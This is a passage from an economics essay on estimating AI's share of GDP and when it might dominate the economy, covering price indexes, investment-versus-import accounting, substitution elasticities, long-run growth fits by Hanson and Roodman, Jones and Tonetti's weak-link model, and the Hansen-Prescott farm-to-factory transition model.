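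Korinek and McKelvey's index follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, while Zhu's estimates how list prices vary with ability across the whole market. The lowest price at each level falls faster than the average price, and a customer who keeps using an expensive model doesn't benefit from the cheaper ones. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of completing a task, whereas Emberson and Roodman estimated a thirteenfold fall each year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 leading models in Emberson and Roodman's dataset, too few to test their estimate.

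Another problem with benchmarks is that a model may have seen the test questions during training. Zhu was able to check nine benchmarks for this and found signs consistent with it in six. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but greatly reduced the estimated fall in prices under two of three statistical methods. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. Even an accurate benchmark may exaggerate economic value if people use powerful models for trivial jobs.

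The even split of computing between training and inference is based on anecdotal reports, but the split has little effect on the nominal total. AI GDP in 2025 would be about $229 billion if inference took a quarter of the computing and about $273 billion if it took three-quarters. The split matters more for real growth, since inference output grew more than four times as much as training output.

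The assumed margin has a larger effect. AI GDP would be $196 billion with no markup on inference and $306 billion with a markup of 100 per cent. But because the growth gap is so wide, either error would move the date when AI reaches half of GDP by only about three months.

A change in margins over time would matter more, because it would distort the growth rate. If the markup had fallen from 50 to 25 per cent during 2025, nominal growth would have been about 118 per cent instead of 145, and the projected date would be about a year later. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that they cannot rule out shrinking margins. They also hold the rental price of each type of chip constant, so they overstate growth if rents fell and understate it if rents rose.

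The nominal estimate is therefore much more certain than the quality-adjusted one. A forecaster who needs AI's share of the economy can use the nominal estimate and avoid the dispute over benchmarks, but it remains uncertain how long growth near 145 per cent will last.

### AI investment in American growth

Most claims that AI is driving the American economy refer to investment. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other items already include them. If an American firm buys a $1 million server assembled in Mexico, investment and imports each rise by $1 million, so GDP does not change.

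Estimates of AI's contribution to growth in 2025 ranged from almost all of it to none. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year, without deducting imports. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, as Gizmodo reported. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that technology investment, after deducting imports, accounted for about a fifth of growth in the first three quarters. It added about 0.3 percentage points to annualised growth in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Without deducting imports, the first-quarter contribution was more than one percentage point.

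US imports of computers and parts nearly doubled in a year, from an annual rate of $226 billion in late 2024 to $436 billion in late 2025, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Imports of goods*. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen estimated AI spending's contribution to GDP growth in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, AI spending contributed 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed 0.73 points even after subtracting imports. These estimates appear in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

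Percentages of growth are a poor way to express these contributions, because total growth can be tiny and statisticians keep revising it. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports revised growth of 0.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2025 and 0.2 per cent for the last quarter. Carpinelli and colleagues had used an earlier figure of minus 0.6 per cent for the first quarter. A contribution of 0.14 points would be 70 per cent of the revised growth in the last quarter, even though it is too small to notice.

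AI's estimated share of economic growth also depends on what is counted as AI. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* calculates this share in three ways for the year to the second quarter of 2026. The broadest definition, which includes medical instruments and photocopiers, gives 50 per cent. Counting only computers and software gives 44 per cent, though this still includes ordinary office machines. Adding data-centre construction and deducting net imports lowers the figure to 36 per cent, and Knightley puts AI's contribution at about a third.

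In the third quarter of 2026, real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment rose strongly, but so did imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI-related investment added, so their net contribution was close to zero.

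National accounts subtract imported AI equipment as an import but also add it as investment or inventories, so buying it does not in itself reduce GDP. Some reports count only the subtraction. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites analysts who estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US growth, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back.

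Stockpiling may also explain part of the weak net figure. A server that arrives in September but goes into use in November counts first as an import and an addition to inventories, and later as investment in equipment. An estimate that subtracts AI imports from AI investment but leaves out inventories would therefore understate AI's contribution in one quarter and overstate it in the next. Inventories did rise in the third quarter, and Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), based on the first estimate, identifies them as the main change from the previous quarter.

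### Building the sector and using it

Most of the output in a data-centre construction boom comes from the old economy. Electricians, builders, power-equipment makers and chip factories earn the money, so Korinek and McKelvey treat their products as imports to the island. The new sector's own output begins when the data centre trains models or sells services.

The AI sector can keep growing while investment's contribution to GDP growth falls. Suppose annual investment in data centres rises from $300 billion to $400 billion in a $31 trillion economy. Before subtracting imports, the increase adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth that year. If investment then stays at $400 billion, it adds nothing further to growth, although the stock of working chips may still be growing quickly. If investment instead falls back to $300 billion, the drop subtracts about 0.3 points from growth, while the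 AI sector may continue to expand. Investment's contribution to growth therefore can't establish on its own whether a takeover has begun or failed.

Carpinelli and colleagues expect the output of new data centres to become comparable to the investment in them. A rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud providers quote yearly rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million for an equivalent rack, so a fully used rack would repay its cost within a year. This is a best case, because large customers negotiate discounts and a surge of new capacity could push rents down.

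How soon that output appears in GDP depends on who buys it. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that final users buy a large share directly, including foreign customers, whose purchases count as exports, and firms that train models, whose purchases count as investment. American households buy little so far. Judging by bank records that Knightley cites, only 2 to 3 per cent of households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month, or roughly $1 billion a year in total. Most domestic sales of AI services must therefore go to businesses, and those sales raise GDP only when the businesses use AI to produce more or to free workers and equipment for other production.

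## Choosing how the outputs of the two sectors combine

How much a business gains from AI depends on what the AI replaces and on what the business still needs people, buildings and materials to do. The share formulas leave this out. They simply add the two sectors' outputs, as if both were coal from different mines. Most products are not such close substitutes. A taxi and a bus can replace each other up to a point, while a van is of little use without a driver. With the same growth rates, a new sector may take over within ten years, need more than a century, or shrink to almost nothing as a share of the economy, depending on how its output combines with everything else.

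### The constant-elasticity form

Economists usually cover all these cases with one equation, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

total output = (N^a + O^a)^(1/a)

N is the new sector's output, O is the old economy's output, and a is a number called the CES power. The elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − a), measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. If the new sector's output becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the old economy's, the ratio of N to O that they buy rises by 1 / (1 − a) per cent.

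When a is 1, the elasticity is infinite and the outputs add. When a is close to 0, the elasticity is close to 1. When a is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the economy needs both outputs. Total output then stays finite even with an unlimited supply of N, because O limits it.

The equation also gives the new sector's share. In a competitive market, the price of a product equals what one more unit of it adds to total output. For N this is (N / total output)^(a − 1), and the expression for O has the same form. Multiplying each price by its quantity and dividing one result by the other gives

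value of N / value of O = (N / O)^a

Suppose the new sector's relative quantity rises tenfold. At an elasticity of 2, a is 0.5. The sector's relative price falls by 68 per cent, so its relative value rises 3.2-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, a is −1. The relative price falls by 99 per cent, so the sector's relative value falls to a tenth of its initial level.

The formula for total growth still holds if each sector is weighted by its share of money value. The next table starts with two sectors of equal value. The new one grows by 10 per cent a year and the old one by 1 per cent, so total output grows by 5.5 per cent at first. The table shows the result after the new sector's quantity has risen tenfold relative to the old sector's.

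| Elasticity | CES power a | New sector's relative value | New sector's share | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (outputs add) | 1 | up 10-fold | 91% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | up 3.2-fold | 76% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 0 | unchanged | 50% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | −1 | down 10-fold | 9% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | −2.3 | down 215-fold | 0.5% | 1.0% |

If the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' outputs is below 1, a sector that grows quickly becomes a smaller share of the economy, and total growth falls towards the rate of the slower sector. Farming's share shrank partly for this reason, since people did not want to eat ten times as much when food became plentiful.

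Multiplying the growth gap in quantities by a gives the gap needed to adjust the takeover dates. If the new sector starts at 0.1 per cent of output and doubles every year while the old economy grows at 3 per cent, it reaches half of output after 10.4 years when the outputs add. This rises to 20.8 years at an elasticity of 2 and about 114 years at 1.1. The new sector never reaches half of output if the elasticity is 1 or less.

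This adjustment applies only to growth in quantity. Growth in money value, such as the AI island's 145 per cent in 2025, already includes the fall in prices, so adjusting it would count that fall twice.

Spending on running AI models rose 2.4-fold in 2025, while quality-adjusted output rose 39-fold on Korinek and McKelvey's price index and about fourfold on Zhu's. After allowing for growth in the rest of the economy, these figures imply an elasticity of about 1.3 on Korinek and McKelvey's index and about 2.5 on Zhu's. Both estimates are above 1, which favours a takeover, but both are probably too high, because many customers were discovering AI that year and would have spent more on it even if prices had not changed.

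### Hanson's fits to two million years

The same equation can describe whole growth modes. Hanson took De Long's series for world output, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, and fitted two curves to the resulting 54 data points. One is a sum of four exponentials, and the other uses the CES form to combine three, with a separate power for each transition.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, four added terms | Became the largest term | Doubling time, CES | Overtook the previous mode |
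|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC (start) | 224,000 years | 2 million BC (start) |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error is 1.8 per cent for the sum and 1.7 per cent for the CES version. The unnamed mode has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson thinks it appears only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry, and a sum of three terms fits visibly worse. The CES version doesn't need this mode because it lets each transition have its own speed. With the same number of adjustable parameters as the sum, the CES version has an 8.5 per cent smaller total squared error.

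The CES power is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson interprets the high power as a sign that farming displaced hunting, since the two competed for land and labour. He interprets the low power as a sign that farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factory technology improved farming.

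In the CES fit, industry did not overtake the older farming mode until 2020. Taken literally, this means that more than half of the world economy in 2000, including offices and factories, still belonged to the farming mode. Hanson therefore looked for something that had been growing at the new pace since well before the transition. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every ten years. He tentatively suggests that the new mode may consist of specialists sharing knowledge rather than of industry as such.

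Hanson then extrapolated to the next mode. If it speeds up growth as much as one of the earlier transitions did, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks on the CES fit. The abstract of Hanson's revised paper, from October 2000, gives a similar doubling time in days. The four-term sum gives a much wider range, from about 18 days to four years.

The dates are even less certain. If each mode lasts until the economy has grown by about as much as it did under hunting or farming, the CES fit puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson finished the paper. A different way of counting the growth in each mode gives 2067 or 2075.

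### Testing the fits

Hanson checked the method by refitting both curves to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry as the fit to the full data, 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but dated the transition to about 2060 instead of 2020.

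A small mistake can cause an error of that size. With a power of 0.094, the weight of industry relative to the older mode grows by only about 1 per cent a year, so underestimating that weight by a third moves the date by forty years.

Growth since 2000 provides another check. Hanson's CES parameters imply that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and those of the four-term sum imply about 2.4-fold. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), it only doubled. The CES version fits the past slightly better but was further off in both tests.

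The fits also rest on very little evidence about transitions. World history contains only two, and each model has eight adjustable parameters. The series contains two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, which is more than 99 per cent of the time covered. One of these, ten thousand people about two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence. Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in a later blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*.

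In the CES fit, the change from foraging to farming is sharp, with farming's weight rising from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years. In the same post, Hanson instead expects growth to have accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, with a transition about as gradual as the industrial one. If he is right, the sharp transition in the fit may be a product of sparse data.

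Standard theory does not allow a CES power above 1, because producers could always run two activities side by side and add up the results. At a power of 2.4, two equal activities together produce only 1.33 times as much as either alone, and the formula for the elasticity gives a meaningless −0.7. A power above 1 can make sense if the two activities get in each other's way, as farmers and hunters on the same land did, but it then measures that interference rather than ease of substitution.

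The industrial power of 0.094 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 1.1, so economists would call farming and industry weak substitutes. Hanson calls them complements because he puts the boundary between complements and substitutes at a power of 1, where outputs add, while economists put it at 0, where the elasticity is 1. The difference matters for any forecast because if the two modes had been complements in the economists' sense, the power would have been negative and the faster mode could never have taken over.

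At an elasticity so close to 1, industry's weight takes about 430 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, from the early nineteenth century to the 2230s. The change in world data may also be slow because industry took two centuries to spread from Britain to other countries, so the world average would have risen gradually even if each country had changed quickly. A forecaster who applies the power of 0.094 to AI assumes that AI will spread across the world about as slowly as factories did.

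Extending the curves backwards shows another limit. In the four-term sum, industry's output halves with every 15 years before 1903, so in the early 1400s it would have been just enough to feed one person. Industrial growth either began later or was much faster at first, and the smooth curve doesn't include either possibility.

### Growth that accelerates without separate modes

Roodman describes the same history with no modes at all. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the world economy:

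growth rate = s × (world output)^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. The full model adds depreciation and random shocks, such as a plague or a change of climate, which could have delayed any advance by centuries. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data going back to 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

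The equation is based on the idea that a larger economy can support more people and more research, and that everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it. Growth therefore speeds up. Each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the times add up to a finite total and projected output becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047. Because physics rules out infinite output, he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. It could speed up greatly, most likely because of AI, or collapse if it uses up something essential.

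Earlier forecasts of this kind are a reason for caution about the date. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing for decades. The best curve of this type that Hanson could fit to world output reached infinity in 2004. Its average error was 10 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for his own models.

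Roodman's curve also fits the recent past poorly. Without shocks and depreciation, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × current growth rate). A date 28 years after 2019 therefore implies that the world economy was already growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but its average growth since 2000 was about 3.6 per cent. Roodman acknowledges the mismatch and points out that income per head in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, which is harder to explain in theory than acceleration.

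Estimates of B vary widely. In 1993, Michael Kremer fitted a related model to a million years of population data and found a value of 1.22. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates have risen roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would make B about 1. At a current growth rate of 3 per cent, infinite output is 61 years away if B is 0.55 and 27 years if it is 1.22.

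Better statistics may not settle the choice between Hanson and Roodman. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a post on the population data and Kremer's model, finds "significant ignorance about pre-modern growth rates" and concludes that history gives less reason to expect an explosion than it might seem. It also reports that Kremer's model may stop predicting runaway growth when estimated with newer data. In a comment on the post, Roodman concedes that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may be no more enlightening than an informal debate.

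The choice still matters for forecasting, because only Hanson's account implies that there will be a small, fast-growing sector to look for in advance. In Roodman's account, growth depends on the size of the whole economy, and there need not be early signs in any particular sector.

### Why slow sectors may hold back the total

Neither kind of curve explains why an economy with one very fast sector might still grow slowly. The economist William Baumol offered an explanation in the 1960s, now called Baumol's cost disease. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' wages have to keep up with wages in jobs where productivity has soared. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying them, a growing share of spending goes to activities whose productivity barely improves, and total growth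 slows.

The argument needs an elasticity below 1. If listeners switch to recordings instead, the concert hall loses share and holds back nothing.

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019 by treating production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over from people. In their model, bottlenecks in the remaining tasks can limit growth, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

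Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since quantified a model of this type in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within each task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti call them weak links because output depends on the task that people and machines do worst. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

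The model gives a simple formula for an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of costs, while nothing else changes. If E is the elasticity between tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(E / (1 − E))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent at 0.3. All the work that people could do remotely on a computer might account for a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by about 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti give 18) and by 50 per cent at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

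These results depend heavily on the elasticity, and the evidence for 0.3 is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of earlier studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

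They also point to computers. The share of American business income that goes to owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent, despite an enormous increase in computing power. Falling prices outweighed rising quantities, as expected with an elasticity below 1. But this evidence comes from machines that mostly worked alongside people, so we can infer little from it about the elasticity for a machine that can do a person's whole job.

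### What Jones and Tonetti's projections show

The formula for infinite productivity holds the list of automated tasks fixed, but over longer periods the growth of that list matters more. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth since then.

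Jones and Tonetti then project this process forward at two speeds, with automation also accelerating research. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than under constant growth. Whether machines eventually take over every task makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

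If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that rate is 0.5 per cent a year.

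The slower projection is close to the threshold above which growth in the model can accelerate without limit. Whether growth crosses it depends on the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. The threshold is about 1.75 per cent a year on Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, and their estimate for American business is 1.7 per cent. They obtained that estimate by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge which of them firms had automated in each decade, a method too imprecise to distinguish between two such similar numbers. Even just above the threshold, growth would accelerate slowly for decades.

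The projections have changed between versions. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, the slower path put income in 2060 at 19 per cent above trend instead of 13. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on a talk by Jones, a newer version apparently uses an elasticity of 0.2 and has growth reaching 13 per cent by 2040 in the fastest case. The choice between the pace of business in general and the pace of the computer industry still changes the result far more than these revisions do.

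### When the brake comes off

Other economists assume that machines can do all human work. Jones and Tonetti name Trammell and Korinek (2020) and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) among those who have shown that growth could then become explosive. Trammell and Korinek survey models of AI and growth, and distinguish machines that produce more machines from those that also improve their own technology. Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise that investment can expand an AI workforce, whereas a human workforce grows only as fast as the population.

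If no task needs a person, output depends only on the amount of capital and how productive it is. Growth then equals

investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti's figures for the present economy are an investment share of 20 per cent, output of 0.4 per unit of capital and depreciation of 5 per cent. If these stayed the same after full automation, growth would be 3 per cent a year. Replacing labour removes the limit that the supply of workers puts on growth, and every improvement in machines then raises the growth rate permanently, but it doesn't cause explosive growth by itself. If the machines' productivity rose by 4 per cent a year, output per unit of capital would double in about 17 years and growth would reach 11 per cent. Raising the investment share to 50 per cent, with no technical progress, would bring growth to 15 per cent. Factories that build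 more factories could raise output per unit of capital much further.

Research strengthens the effect. The number of people limits how fast human researchers can produce new ideas, but the number of AI researchers would grow with output. Roodman's analysis similarly finds that in models where production can expand every input, including technology, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy tends to speed up or shrink. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that some input, typically population, grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output.

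Jones and Tonetti disagree with the optimists about whether any essential task will go on needing people, and about how long it will take to automate the rest. The two sides don't need to disagree about the elasticity between tasks, because Jones and Tonetti's own model, with an elasticity of 0.3, produces an explosion once machines can do everything. Their January draft and later versions all treat that as one possible outcome. If machines did 95 per cent of tasks infinitely well and people did the other 5 per cent, output would be only about 3.6 times as high at an elasticity of 0.3. Automating the last 5 per cent would remove that limit.

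*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. Jones and Tonetti list work that might need people for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and teaching a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, largely because of general-purpose robots, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

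Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, which goes too far. If energy, land or a rare material became the scarce input, a low elasticity would still limit total output to what that input allowed. The outcome depends on whether investment can produce more of the scarce input. A machine economy can build power stations when it runs short of electricity, but it cannot produce more land, or human carers for patients who insist on them.

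A forecaster must therefore look for inputs that are essential, hard to replace and impossible to make more of. If there are none, adding the two sectors' outputs is a fair approximation and the early takeover dates apply. If there is even one, the new sector can grow very fast and still end up with a small share of the economy, while most income goes to whoever supplies that input.

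## Modelling the switch from farming on fixed land to industry

For most of history, production depended on land, and people could not make more of it. Hansen and Prescott built the standard model of how economies escaped that limit. Their paper's title, *Malthus to Solow*, refers to the move from a Malthusian economy to one like that in Robert Solow's 1950s growth model, which does not include land.

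They based their account of the Malthusian era on English records. Real wages in 1264 were about the same as the average for 1750–1800. Between 1410 and 1510, after repeated plagues, the population was about a third below its trend and real wages were more than 50 per cent above normal. Land rents rose and fell with the population.

### Two ways to make one good

The model contains a single good, which people can consume or invest. Family farms make it with capital (K), labour (L) and land (T), while factories need only capital and labour. With the exponents that Hansen and Prescott chose, the two technologies are

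farm output = F × K^0.1 × L^0.6 × T^0.3

factory output = M × K^0.4 × L^0.6

F and M are the productivity of farms and factories, meaning how much each produces from given inputs. In a competitive market, an input's exponent is also its share of income, so landowners receive 30 per cent of farm output as rent.

The exponents in each equation add up to 1, so doubling every input doubles output. But the amount of land is fixed, so doubling workers and capital raises farm output by only 62 per cent, whereas it doubles factory output.

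The last part of the model makes population growth depend on income. When living standards rise above their usual level, the population grows faster, the land becomes more crowded and wages fall back. In Hansen and Prescott's calibration, farm productivity grows by about 0.09 per cent a year, which is enough to support population growth of 0.3 per cent a year with wages unchanged.

### When the first factory becomes profitable

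Let w be the wage and R the cost of renting a unit of capital, both measured in units of the good. A factory that keeps its costs as low as possible spends 40 per cent of its budget on capital and 60 per cent on labour. Each unit of spending therefore buys 0.4/R of capital and 0.6/w of labour. The factory makes a profit if these inputs produce more than one unit of output, which gives the threshold

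M > (R / 0.4)^0.4 × (w / 0.6)^0.6

Until a factory opens, farms alone determine wages and the cost of capital. Workers receive 60 per cent of farm output and owners of capital receive 10 per cent. Substituting these payments into the threshold gives

M × K^0.4 × L^0.6 > 0.57 × farm output

where K and L are now all the capital and labour in the economy. The left-hand side is what the country would produce if everyone worked in factories. The first factory therefore becomes profitable when a fully industrial economy would still produce only 57 per cent as much as the farms do. Factories pay no rent for land, and they get more out of extra capital than crowded farms can.

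Below the threshold, an improvement in factory technology only reduces the loss a factory would make, so nobody builds one. In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, factory productivity rises eightfold over 175 years without affecting output, wages or employment.

The economy switches to industry because factory productivity rises while the threshold it must reach stays constant. The threshold depends only on wages and the cost of capital, and population growth holds both constant in a Malthusian economy. Steady productivity growth, however slow, will eventually reach it, so Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable as long as productivity keeps growing. The switch requires no change in tastes, policy or the rate of invention.

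A forecaster could not see such a switch coming from output figures, and would have to compare the new technology's costs with the old one's at current wages. If labour now limits growth as land once did, the forecaster would compare the cost of having a machine do a job with the cost of paying a person to do it.

### The simulated transition

Once factories are profitable, workers and capital move from farms to factories until each earns the same in both. Wages then rise with factory productivity. Population growth has less and less effect on wages, because factories can take on more workers and capital without running short of land. Farming never disappears, because a few workers with all the land would be very productive, but its share of the economy approaches zero.

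Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk later ran the model on English data in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events* (2020). The table compares the two calibrations, with growth rates converted to yearly figures.

| | Hansen and Prescott | Hansen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one period | 35 years | 25 years |
| Labour's share of income, farms and factories | 60% | 65% |
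| Land's share of farm income | 30% | 25% |
| Capital's share of factory income | 40% | 35% |
| Growth of farm productivity before the switch | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Long-run growth of factory productivity | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Long-run growth of income per head | 2.0% | 1.5% |

In the original simulation, farming's share of capital and labour falls below 1 per cent after three generations, or about a century. Growth in output per worker rises gradually towards its long-run rate. Population growth speeds up until the population doubles every 35 years, then slows as people become richer.

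In the model, land becomes less valuable relative to output. Hansen and Prescott point to a similar decline in the United States, where farmland was worth 88 per cent of a year's GDP in 1870, 37 per cent in 1929 and 9 per cent in 1990.

England's transition was much slower than the model's. *A Model of Historical Evolution of Output and Population* (Bar and Leukhina, 2005) reports that about 40 per cent of workers in England and Wales already had non-rural jobs in the 1550s, and that this share took more than four centuries to reach 98 per cent. The model's transition is faster partly because its workers can change jobs without retraining or moving costs. All capital in the model also wears out within one 35-year period, so nobody has old farm equipment still worth using.

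### The model on six centuries of English data

Hansen and colleagues used estimates by the economic historian Gregory Clark for 1245 to 1845, and added the plagues as shocks to the population. Their version follows the ups and downs of English income per head quite well. They chose the path of factory productivity so that it would cross the threshold in 1745, so the model doesn't predict when industry began. In that first period, factories employ 12 per cent of labour and 31 per cent of capital, and their share of labour passes 95 per cent in 1895.

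One of their experiments tests whether better farming would have delayed industry by keeping workers on farms longer. In Clark's data, farm productivity peaks in the fifteenth century and then falls. Hansen and colleagues reran the model with productivity growing steadily after 1445 instead. The first factories still opened in 1745. By then the population had grown, and wages and the threshold had returned to their usual levels.

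Part of the fall in productivity may be a data error. Bouscasse and colleagues found a mistake in Clark's 2010 series that creates a false drop of about 22 per cent between 1540 and 1550. In their own estimates, productivity falls much less between 1450 and 1600.

In Hansen and Prescott's model, high wages delay industry because they make factory labour expensive. Bouscasse and colleagues summarise a nearly opposite argument from the economic historian Robert Allen, who holds that Britain's high wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines such as the spinning jenny. The model leaves out this effect because its factory productivity grows at the same rate whatever the wage.

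### A version with labour alone

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, remove capital from the model and treat population growth as given. The threshold becomes simpler: the first worker leaves the land when a factory worker produces more than the last worker adds to farm output. After that, farming's share of workers falls at a constant rate:

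yearly rate of decline = (growth of factory productivity − earlier growth of output per head) / land's share of farm income

"Earlier" here means before the switch. Suppose output per head was flat then and factory productivity grows by 1 per cent a year. To match the resulting rise in factory wages, farms have to lose enough workers each year to raise the output added by the last worker by 1 per cent. If landowners receive 30 per cent of farm income, farming's share of workers has to fall by about 3.3 per cent a year, which halves it every 21 years.

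In the threshold model, the largest movement of workers comes right after the switch, because factories can immediately hire as many people as they want. Two constant growth rates produce an S-curve instead. Britain looked more like the S-curve, since its modern sector was still small in 1830. The threshold model is therefore more useful for explaining why a switch begins than for judging how fast it will go.

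Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke use the constant rate of decline to date the start of each country's transition. They extend the trend in farming's share of employment since the Second World War back to the year when the share would have been 100 per cent. This gives 1812 for the United Kingdom and 1875 for the United States, and output per head grew faster after those dates than before.

The dates should not be taken literally, since rural work occupied only about 60 per cent of English labour as early as 1600. The trend fits the United States fairly well. It implies that 45 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with an actual share of about 40 per cent. For France it implies 75 per cent, compared with an actual 41 per cent. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke acknowledge that France is an anomaly.

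The other test concerns the speed of the transition. If the model is right, the gap between current and long-run growth should close at the same rate as farming's share of workers declines. In Britain, 0.997 of the growth gap remains after one year, compared with 0.979 of farming's share. The paper describes these fractions as almost equal, but the small difference compounds. Farming's share halves every 33 years, while the growth gap takes about 230 years to halve. The American figures are closer, at 22 and 30 years.

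### Productivity from outside

Hansen and Prescott assume that factory productivity grows at the same rate whether everyone works in factories or nobody does. In practice, people improve machines partly by building and running them, so an unused technology would probably improve more slowly. The switch could then come much later, or never. Hansen and Prescott also note that government policy can hold factory productivity down, and suggest that institutions may explain why England industrialised before China.

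Robert Tamura's 2002 model explains the switch without assuming productivity growth from outside the model. As Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke describe it, people accumulate skills, which lower the cost of trade and eventually make the industrial technology worth using. Other economists also explain where technical progress comes from. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, technical progress raises the value of education, so parents have fewer children and educate them better, and those children then speed up progress further.

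### A fixed link from income to population

Hansen and Prescott fitted the link between income and population growth to historical data. Population growth rises until living standards are twice their Malthusian level, then falls, reaching zero when living standards reach 18 times that level. Hansen and Prescott don't explain the reversal and leave that question to later research.

Bar and Leukhina keep the same two technologies but let parents choose how many children to have. They then test how much of English history can be explained by productivity growth and lower child mortality. Productivity growth accounts for 76 per cent of the rise in income per head between 1700 and 1950 and nearly all of the fall in land's share of income, but almost none of the fall in birth rates. Lower child mortality accounts for 60 per cent of the fall in birth rates, because parents needed fewer births to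 have as many surviving children as they wanted. If Bar and Leukhina are right, rising incomes were not the main reason population growth slowed.

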